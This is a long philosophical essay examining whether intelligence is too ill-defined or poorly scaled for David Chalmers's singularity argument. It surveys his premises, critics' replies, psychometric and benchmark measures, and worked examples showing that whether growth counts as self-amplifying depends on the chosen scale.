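# Is intelligence too ill-defined for Chalmers's singularity argument?

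## Chalmers's argument and the measure it assumes

An intelligence explosion, which many writers call the singularity, is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than humans design machines more intelligent than themselves, and so on until the latest machines are far more intelligent than any human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the case for it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

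Chalmers compares machines with humans, and each generation of machines with the one before, by how intelligent they are. Critics who raise the measurement objection answer that there is no single property to compare, or that nobody has a proper scale for it. People often treat three separate complaints as one: that intelligence is undefined, that it has no scale, and that having more of it does not help a system produce still more. Length, for example, has a perfect scale, but being longer does not help an object produce longer objects.

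### Good's reasoning and Chalmers's premises

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) Chalmers quotes at the start of his paper. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

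Good's wording compares machine and human activity by activity, which requires no overall score. Chalmers replaces it with three labels that do require one. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

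1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. The extension premise: once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. The amplification premise: once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, which are events or choices that stop humans or AI systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to halt the research would be a defeater.

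Chalmers argues for the equivalence premise on the grounds that the brain is a machine that people will learn to emulate, and that deliberate engineering should be able to produce what blind evolution did, but faster. He argues for the extension premise on the grounds that AI will probably come from a method that engineers can easily improve, such as machine learning. Both premises require only a measure of whether a machine matches or exceeds a human.

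### The amplification step

The third premise contains Good's idea, and Chalmers argues for it generation by generation. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. If every machine in the series creates the next, the series has no end, and Chalmers infers that it will eventually reach AI++.

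δ stays fixed throughout. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to commentators, Chalmers points out that this definition excludes a series whose gains shrink towards zero. The definition does not guarantee that the machines will exist, so he also needs the claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. This claim rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

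An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. If the human designers score 100, AI₁ scores 110, and each later generation improves on the last by the same 10 percent, then AI₄₉ passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score. But Chalmers also describes a pattern of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, every machine is still more intelligent than its creator, and the scores rise forever, but they never reach 122.

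The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and tries to assume as little as he can. The thesis only has to hold for some suitable class of systems, for one value of δ, and for a limited number of generations (say, 100), provided that these are enough to reach AI++. In his reply, he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on either.

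### Three places for a measure

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, treats the choice of a quantity as the first component of any claim of this kind. In Chalmers's argument, the quantity must show that AI₁ exceeds AI₀, by how much, and that the steps add up to something far greater than human intelligence. These three uses require scales of different strength.

The standard classification of scales comes from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Finishing places in a marathon form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Finishing times form a ratio scale. Zero seconds means no time at all, so a four-hour run lasts twice as long as a two-hour run. An interval scale lies between the two, because equal differences on it are meaningful but ratios are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement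 in Science* gives the example of temperature. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30 degrees, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the first object is about 10 percent hotter.

An ordinal scale is enough to say that AI₁ exceeds AI₀, but not that it does so by at least δ. Finishing places in a race don't show whether the gap between third and fourth is larger than the gap between seventh and eighth, and "a lead of at least δ" likewise has no meaning if machines are only ranked. An interval scale is enough if δ is a difference, but a ratio scale is needed if δ is a percentage, as in the example of diminishing returns.

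The third job is harder because, as Chalmers admits, someone could deny that any number of steps of size δ adds up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. He rules this out by making δ a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This requires a ratio scale on which people would recognise a hundredfold increase as superintelligence. The choice of scale matters because, as he concedes, an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it.

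Existing measures of intelligence do not reach this standard. Stevens placed intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and thought it unnecessary to say what zero intelligence would mean. A recent scale for machines is stronger, but its zero is also not meaningful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, or standard test sets, into one capability number per model, while acknowledging that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 scored 2.65. The zero point is the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and any other zero would fit the data equally well. The scale can therefore show that a third model, o1-mini, lies about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It cannot show that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable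 as GPT-4, because moving the zero down by ten units would reduce that ratio to 1.09.

### What Chalmers grants at the outset

Before defending any of his premises, Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and that systems can be ranked by how much of it they have. Without that assumption, the labels AI+ and AI++ would be meaningless. He adopts what he calls a simplifying assumption, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and promises a later version of the argument that relies on particular cognitive capacities instead.

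Chalmers adds two stipulations. The first is that a system's intelligence depends only on its behaviour, meaning the physical outputs it produces or is disposed to produce. This lets him set aside the argument of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. He thinks the conclusion stays interesting either way, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The stipulation specifies what kind of evidence counts but doesn't supply a scale, since someone would still have to decide how to weigh one kind of output against another.

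The second stipulation is that speed alone does not count, so a machine that does the same thinking twice as fast is no more intelligent than before. This distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed-up in computing, but it makes intelligence harder to measure, because speed is the one ingredient whose multiples are easy to state. The boundary between speed and intelligence is also partly a matter of choice. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he places it many levels beyond humans. He suggests separating faster processing from better algorithms as far as possible, then stipulating which improvements count as increases in intelligence.

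### The general factor in people and in machines

The assumption that intelligence is one measurable thing has support in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In large groups, scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning nearly all correlate positively. A statistical procedure can extract one general factor, called g, that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the people tested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. Values of g from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

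Researchers disagree about what g is. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that the most common interpretation treats it as a real attribute of people that causes their performance on the tests. The rival view treats it as a consequence of that performance, a summary of the scores with no causal role. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one way this could happen, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and the overlap is enough to make the scores correlate even if no general ability exists. In that case, a designer who wanted more g would have no single capacity to increase.

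Even if the causal interpretation is right, g doesn't provide the measure Chalmers needs, because it places members of a population only relative to one another. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, but that factor comes from tests on mice and ranks them against each other. It doesn't measure the distance between a mouse and a person, which the definition of AI++ relies on.

Researchers can now check whether machines have a general factor of their own. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 90 percent of the variance among 19 language models with complete scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both figures are higher than for humans, which is evidence against the idea that machine abilities are a collection of unrelated skills.

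But the cause may be different. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a proxy for model size, and human populations have no comparable scaling law. Krakauer adds that AI models are not a sample from a natural population. Developers build new models to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text, and tune them to known benchmarks. All three practices would raise scores together even if no common ability lay behind them.

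The factor has also weakened. Krakauer found that it explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 percent among models from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But if a year of engineering can weaken these correlations, we cannot assume that they will hold among machines that other machines design.

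### The doubts Chalmers lists

Chalmers states the argument in terms of intelligence, then sets out three ways to question that notion. Some opponents hold that there is no such thing as intelligence, or at least no single thing, because there are many ways to evaluate a cognitive agent and none deserves the name. Others might accept a standard notion for humans but doubt that it extends to arbitrary non-human systems. Or they might point out that general intelligence correlates with other abilities within humans but need not do so across other systems.

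The doubt about correlations would remain even if we had a good measure of machine intelligence. Chalmers says that, depending on the measure, intelligence might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom, so a machine could score far above any human and still lack abilities that people care about. None of the three doubts is about the measurement scale. A defender could answer them all by showing that every system shares one property and that the correlations hold everywhere, but would still have only a ranking, and a ranking gives no meaning to δ or "far greater".

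## What the critics said about intelligence, and Chalmers's replies

The measurement objection predates the published argument. Chalmers (2010) thanks the people who discussed the material with him at earlier talks, including one at the City University of New York, where the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him speak in November 2009. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. He added that intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure, and that nobody could tell AI from AI+ without measuring intelligence.

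Several people in the audience, Pigliucci among them, put this problem to Chalmers. By Pigliucci's account, Chalmers answered that the argument depends only on a quantity "G", which a mathematical function connects to a set of cognitive capacities, and not on human intelligence, computing power or intelligence in some broader sense. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had not specified the quantity, the capacities or the function. So Chalmers had his main reply ready before the paper appeared, and more than two years before the symposium in which most of his critics wrote.

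Chalmers's paper answers part of the complaint by defining each label by comparison with humans, but such a definition is only as clear as the comparison. Chalmers wrote that AI++ would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium replaces the mouse with an ant. The general idea stays the same, but on a real scale of intelligence the replacement would change the level required for AI++, and a reader could work out by how much.

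Pigliucci also thought that Chalmers had started from the growth of computing power and so should have drawn a conclusion about computing power, which is not the same as intelligence. Chalmers denied at the talk that he was extrapolating, and he supports his published premises in other ways.

### Dennett on human-centred measures

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the symposium, which contained 26 commentaries. By Chalmers's count, seven were wholeheartedly sceptical about a singularity and three mildly so. Very few of the sceptics made the measurement objection.

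The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closest to objecting that intelligence is too ill-defined, though only in passing. His commentary is mainly about Chalmers's view of consciousness, and Chalmers finds in it just one concrete objection to the singularity argument. Dennett holds that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so centred on human beings that it will distort what it is supposed to measure.

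Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure will at least capture something humans care about. If the argument is sound on that measure, its conclusion will matter a great deal. He adds that the argument may also work on a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise.

Chalmers's reply defends the importance of the conclusion, but Dennett's complaint was about distortion. If researchers gave a person, a mouse and an ant a set of problems written for people, the mouse and the ant would both score zero, so their scores would not measure how far the person is beyond either of them. Machines that solve every problem would also all get the same score. A test can therefore measure something people value and still fail to separate AI+ from AI++. Chalmers's reply is also conditional on the argument being sound, which requires the valued ability to help machines design better machines.

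Dennett did not press the point when he and Chalmers spoke in public seven years later. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), a transcript of their conversation, Chalmers's working definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a very wide range of goals. Dennett replies that he disagrees with almost nothing Chalmers has said. He compares many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but not worth building, and argues that people should want intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

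### Understanding, embodiment and culture

Three other commentators thought AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence. As Chalmers reads them, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield is worried about understanding, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen about embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn about culture.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote a chapter defending the possibility of an intelligence explosion, cite Greenfield for objections to human-centred notions of intelligence. That description fits Dennett better. According to Awret's summary, Greenfield mainly argues that the brain is non-computational, so she rejects the claims that it is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. This attacks the equivalence premise. If the attack succeeded, Chalmers would lose what he now treats as the primary argument for that premise, even if psychologists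 had a perfect scale of intelligence. Greenfield does complain about a missing definition, but of "singularity" rather than "intelligence", and Chalmers points out that he defined "singularity" in the first sentence of his paper.

Heylighen argues that a brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a robotic body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. The simulation would take more resources but leave the argument otherwise unchanged. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values would slow the supposed explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values require a rich environment, so the objection does not apply to an AI that has one. This second dispute is about whether intelligence amplifies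 itself, which a definition of intelligence would not settle.

Nunn is closer to the measurement objection. According to Awret, Nunn holds that information is intrinsically contextual, which makes it harder to improve the definition of intelligence. If the value of information depends on the setting, a score earned in one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another. Chalmers's proposal to build culture into the machine would supply a context, but no common scale for comparing systems in different contexts.

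Chalmers also has a more general reply to all three commentators. He writes that nothing in his argument requires intelligence to be information-processing. A critic who thinks that intelligence is really understanding can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" in the argument. In that version, emulation and evolution give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, improved methods will produce machines with greater understanding, and those machines will create others with greater understanding still.

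That last step assumes that understanding comes in comparable degrees. Within one subject it often does, since a chemistry professor understands chemical bonds better than a first-year student. But if one machine understands chemistry better and another understands people better, there may be no fact about which has more understanding overall. Understanding therefore has the same measurement problem as the term it replaces.

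It also requires a new proportionality thesis about understanding. Chalmers describes a case where such a thesis looks doubtful. After a teacher in an audience at Berkeley remarked that his reasoning might apply to teaching, he wrote a version of Good's argument about a "superteacher", who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that people could train a superteacher. He adds that even if one teacher is 10 percent better than another, the better teacher's pupils need not be 10 percent better than the other's, and that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. These doubts are about amplification, and they would remain even if teaching ability could be measured perfectly.

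### IQ points and computational classes

The economist Robin Hanson, one of two commentators who proposed quantities of their own, accepts all three premises. Chalmers reports that Hanson still finds the conclusion too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is already growing. IQ scores rise by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and culture develops as well. Chalmers replies that the Flynn effect would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++.

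The arithmetic is right, but it extends the IQ scale far beyond the people it was designed for. Like g, an IQ score only places people relative to one another, so it cannot show whether 90 points is a large or small part of the distance to AI++. In Awret's summary, Hanson also disputes whose intelligence should count, and wants to track collective cognitive achievements instead of the abilities of individual systems. Chalmers responds that economic and cultural growth is unlikely to multiply the intelligence of communities by the ratio of human to mouse intelligence within centuries. That comparison requires another scale that applies to communities.

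The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord relies on a much more precise distinction, between what an ordinary computer can compute and what a hypothetical, more powerful kind of machine could. He argues that ordinary systems can never create the more powerful kind, and concludes that AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answers that a system's computational class does not determine its intelligence. If humans belong to the ordinary class, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, and the class may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein.

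This is a good answer to Bringsjord, but it relies on the ordinary notion of intelligence. Chalmers objects that computational class is too different from that notion to be relevant to the argument. He therefore still needs the ordinary notion to decide which properties can take the place of intelligence.

### McDermott on extendible methods

The AI researcher Drew McDermott questions the methods for building AI, not the definition of intelligence. Chalmers's extension premise relies on methods that can easily be improved, which he calls "extendible". His candidates are direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. According to Awret, McDermott argues that none of the three is extendible. He adds that hardware may not be extendible either, because breakthroughs in its design are discontinuous and unpredictable.

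Chalmers replies that McDermott has mistaken the role of these methods, which serve only to get from AI to AI+. A small, finite improvement is enough for that. He does not expect a single method to lead all the way to AI++, because more intelligent systems will invent new and better methods. This answers the demand for unlimited extendibility, but it leaves the proportionality thesis as the only support for the amplification premise. McDermott's separate objection to that premise is that a series of ever-smaller gains can reach a limit.

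The record since 2012 favours Chalmers on the narrower point. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which is evidence that engineers can extend machine learning over a considerable range.

McDermott (2012) gave the strongest form of the objection in *Theorem (informal statement)*, where he claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. For example, checking a completed sudoku is easy, but solving a very large one seems much harder. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case McDermott's theorem would rule out extendible methods.

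Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that the two classes are probably different but deny that this makes an intelligence explosion less plausible. In the online discussion *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*, Muehlhauser reports that he sent McDermott their rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it. He adds that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication. Another participant points out that McDermott had also asked whether existing methods are extendible enough, and Muehlhauser concedes that the rebuttal did not cover everything. The theorem alone would not settle the matter, because a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without being able to solve every problem in NP quickly, which humans presumably cannot do either.

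The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that if a singularity is likely, then we are probably simulated beings whose creators will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and threaten them. Chalmers answers that the creators would leave most simulations unobserved and could guard against leaks, so these simulations would pose little danger to them. Prinz's scenario is a defeater that could stop the rise to AI++ whether or not anyone can measure that rise.

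### Hutter's definition

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also asks for a definition, although he writes that he essentially agrees with Chalmers. He complains that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition. Chalmers argues that something like intelligence exists, that many cognitive capacities correlate with it and that these capacities might explode, and he infers that intelligence might explode too. Hutter mostly accepts this reasoning, but he cannot tell from it what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like, or how anyone would recognise an intelligence explosion.

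Hutter illustrates the problem with a virtual world that runs faster and faster. If everything in it speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change. Outside observers soon cannot follow events and may eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Chalmers is more confident that people would notice, because some processes would probably not speed up and would serve for comparison, and because better algorithms would bring differences in quality as well as speed. He has little to add to the rest of Hutter's analysis, and he neither adopts nor rejects Hutter's definition.

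Later writers have counted the complaint as an objection to the singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the counterarguments collected by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, and cites Hutter for it. But Hutter does not think that intelligence is indefinable. He mentions a collection of more than 70 definitions and prefers the one that he developed with Shane Legg, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a score, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

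Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing actions based on past observations and rewards. The environment μ responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from zero to one. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards for every environment a computer could simulate.

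The definition answers several of the earlier complaints. It does not refer to human beings, and like Chalmers's first stipulation it depends only on behaviour. But it is much less useful as a practical measure. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights also make its units hard to interpret. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it counts 1/1,024 as much. Going from total failure to perfect success in the more complex environment would therefore raise an agent's score by less than an improvement of a thousandth of the maximum reward in the simpler one.

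Υ also has a maximum, which belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI that no real computer can implement. Hutter illustrates the limit with noughts and crosses, where nobody can play more intelligently than a player who follows the best strategy. He says that, at face value, such a limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. The consequence for Chalmers depends on how close humans are to the maximum. No agent can score above one, so if the most intelligent human scores more than 0.01, no machine could be 100 times as intelligent on this scale. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but cannot rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny lead in Υ might decide which agents survive or hold power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

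*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that METR time horizons, which rate an AI system by how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete, can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. An infinite score on such a measure would therefore not establish an explosion, just as the limit on Υ does not rule out an enormous change in what machines can do.

Muehlhauser and Salamon propose another general definition of intelligence, as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is an agent's ability to steer the world towards outcomes that it prefers. Like Υ, this definition applies to any agent with goals, but unlike Υ, it depends on how efficiently the agent uses resources. If a new machine has five times the optimization power of its predecessor but uses ten times the resources, it is half as intelligent by this definition.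 Its Υ will still be higher if the extra power brings it more reward across the range of environments. Whether a machine has designed a successor more intelligent than itself can therefore depend on which definition is used. Hutter similarly asks whether a program is more intelligent than one that behaves identically but runs more slowly. It is not by Chalmers's stipulation about speed, but it is on a measure that counts computing time as a resource.

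## The argument restated without intelligence, and the problem of scale

Whether a machine has designed something more intelligent than itself may depend on which reasonable definition of intelligence we use. One way to avoid this problem is to restate the argument without intelligence, as Chalmers does in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", the third section of his 2010 paper. He refers instead to cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities in which one system can exceed another.

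In the original argument, intelligence was both what grew from one generation to the next and what made the growth important. Chalmers assigns these two roles to separate capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means roughly that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. People also care about the ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace. Many of these abilities don't amplify themselves, so Chalmers expects them to explode only if they correlate with one that does.

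The restatement answers the complaint that intelligence is undefined or is not a single thing. Someone who believes in dozens of unrelated mental abilities can still accept the argument, provided that one of them amplifies itself and an important ability increases along with it. We need the formal version to see whether the restatement also answers the complaint about scale.

### The definitions and the proof

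A parameter is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity. Chalmers defines two ways for one parameter to track another:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). For example, if a has 10 percent more G than b, it must have at least 10 percent more H.
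- G loosely tracks H if, for every level y, there is some level x such that all systems with G above x have H above y.

He also defines G′ as the highest G that a system can give to something it creates. If the best machine that humans can build has a G of 110, the G′ of humans is 110. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can create a system with more G than they have and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from humans. A system is downstream if humans create it directly or through a chain of machines, with G rising at every step.

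The argument now has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans.
2. G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from humans.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be G++ and H++, which are systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

To see how the proof works, suppose that humans have a G of 100 and build a machine with a G of 110. The ratio between them, which Chalmers again calls δ, is 1.1, so strict tracking means that the machine's G′ is at least 1.1 times the humans' G′. The humans' G′ is at least 110, so the machine's is at least 121, and it can build a successor with a G of at least 121. By the same reasoning, the successor can build a machine with a G of at least 133.1. After n generations G is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes a hundred times the human level by the 49th generation, as in the original argument, and eventually passes any number.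 H then follows from the second premise, because a high enough G guarantees any given level of H.

Chalmers weakens these premises in several ways. As with the proportionality thesis, the tracking only has to hold for a finite number of generations, and only within one type of system if such systems can create more of their own type. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, 73 generations that each raise G by 10 percent are enough. The argument also works if G does not amplify itself alone, as long as high values of G and H together lead to significantly higher values of both.

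Finally, G can track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, instead of H itself. Chalmers's example is happiness. Better designers may not be happier, but they may well be better at creating happy systems, which they could create as offshoots while the main line of machines continues.

### The same machines on three scales

All these versions still use the ratios in the definition of strict tracking. But a parameter counts as measuring a capacity if it puts systems in the right order. Chalmers notes in parentheses that one might also require the degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", but he doesn't include this in the definition or explain how to check it. Without this requirement, any other set of positive numbers in the same order measures the capacity equally well. Those numbers can have different ratios, so a capacity can be self-amplifying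 on one parameter and not on another.

Chalmers does not give an example, but one can be constructed from his definitions. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes a case of diminishing returns in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. An AI system could improve this way forever without doubling its intelligence. If humans score 1 and the first machine scores 1.5, the series runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on towards 2. Suppose each machine is the best its creator can build, nobody builds any others, and no possible system scores 2 or more.

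On this scale, the first premise is false. The first machine has 1.5 times as much G as humans, but only 1.17 times as much G′ (1.75 compared with 1.5).

We can now replace each score x with 1/(2 − x). Higher scores remain higher, so the new numbers measure the same capacity, but the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8. The first machine has twice the G and twice the G′ of humans, and each later machine has twice the G and G′ of the one before it, so the first premise is true.

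If we then replace each of these new scores with one plus its logarithm to base 2, the series becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. The first machine still has twice as much G as humans, but its G′ is 3 and theirs is 2, so the ratio is only 1.5 and the first premise is false again.

| | Original score (x) | 1/(2 − x) | One plus the log of the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI₁ | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
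| AI₂ | 1.75 | 4 | 3 |
| AI₃ | 1.875 | 8 | 4 |
| AI₇ | 1.992 | 128 | 8 |
| Is G self-amplifying? | No | Yes | No |
| First machine at 100 times the human level | None | AI₇ | AI₉₉ |

The machines in all three columns have the same designs and can solve the same problems. But if G++ means a hundred times the human level, the seventh machine is the first to reach it on one scale, the ninety-ninth is the first on another, and no machine reaches it on Walsh's.

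Taking logarithms makes the first premise false, but the scores still rise without limit, so G still reaches any level even though Chalmers's proof no longer shows that it will. Changing x to 1/(2 − x) is more drastic, because it turns a series with a limit into one without. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, but x and 1/(2 − x) are not. Switching between similar measures can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity in a finite time.

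### Shrinking gains and fixed steps

Several participants in the debate noticed that growth depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers conceded that his original argument would fail on some rescaled measures, such as a logarithmic one. Hutter, whose own measure Υ has a maximum, uses chess to show that rescaling can also remove a maximum. If a score I cannot exceed 1, then 1/(1 − I) still has no upper limit. A player whose score I improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 on the second scale.

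Walsh calls the problem a "quibble". He points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure it on a logarithmic scale. He then assumes that intelligence can be measured, and that a singularity means exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". But Walsh needs a suitable scale as much as his opponents do, because his diminishing returns also depend on how large each gain is. The gains that halve at each step in his series become doublings on the second scale in the table.

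The same problem affects an exchange between McDermott and Chalmers. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) objects that a series of exponentially smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replies that each step has a minimum size of δ.

His definitions exclude such a series. But McDermott's "exponentially smaller" and Chalmers's "at least δ" both describe the size of a gap between two machines, so both depend on a scale. The machines in the table fit McDermott's description on the first scale and Chalmers's on the second, so the two positions could describe the same machines. To really disagree, McDermott and Chalmers would need to agree on a scale or make different predictions about what some machine will be able to do.

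### Are intuitive measures enough?

Chalmers defends the original argument against rescaling by saying that we should consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones, so that the conclusion means that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. The restated argument needs the same defence.

The defence does exclude some contrived scales. For any endless series in which each machine builds a slightly better one, we could score the first machine 2, the second 4, the third 8, and so on. The first premise would then be true of the series, however trivial the improvements were. But this scale isn't an intuitive measure of anything except the number of generations.

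It is harder to say whether intuition can choose between two serious measures. Chess is a good test because people mostly agree about which players are better. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points higher than an opponent's should score about 64 percent against them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that, apart from some arbitrary constants, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other, so a player rated 100 points higher is about 1.8 times as strong.

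*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that chess programs had historically gained about 50 Elo points per year. This growth is linear in Elo points but exponential in strength, at about a third per year. Over 30 years, the programs would gain 1,500 points, or become about 5,600 times as strong.

The post argues that Elo is the more natural measure. Chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into 200-point classes. But some readers had told the author that linear gains in Elo were really exponential gains in quality. Another reader objected that we know only the order of the players, so any numerical measure of their quality is arbitrary.

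Princeton CITP replies that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. But the size of an improvement is still ambiguous. If a system's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, that can correctly be described as a 1.1-fold increase in right answers or a tenfold reduction in errors.

The case for Elo also doesn't help Chalmers much. Evenly spaced classes suggest that equal differences in rating represent equal differences in skill. But strict tracking requires meaningful ratios, and Elo ratings don't have them because the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. The strength scale does have meaningful ratios, but chess players don't normally use it to describe skill.

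Critics of the singularity also need a reason to prefer their scale. In an earlier post, Princeton CITP used the linear rise in Elo ratings to suggest that more intelligent machines might be only slightly better at designing other machines. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses similar evidence from chess and Go to argue that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. It invites defenders to propose measures that show consistent exponential growth instead. Chess strength is one such measure, and it is calculated from the same results as Elo.

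Outside chess, we have even less evidence. Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis plausible, "at least given an intuitive intelligence measure". His evidence is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the large difference between a computer and nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* answers that the difference in ability may not have been small, since Turing's design could show that he was far ahead of his contemporaries. To decide between these readings, we would need to measure the gap between the designers and the gap between their designs on the same scale, which Chalmers's appeal to intuition does not provide.

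### What a change of scale leaves alone

Some facts don't depend on the scale. If one system has more of a capacity than another, it still has more after any rescaling that counts as measuring that capacity. Rescaling also doesn't change whether a system can do a stated task, such as proving a particular theorem. Princeton CITP notes that a perfect chess player always chooses an optimal move, so no player can have a higher rating on either the Elo scale or the exponential one.

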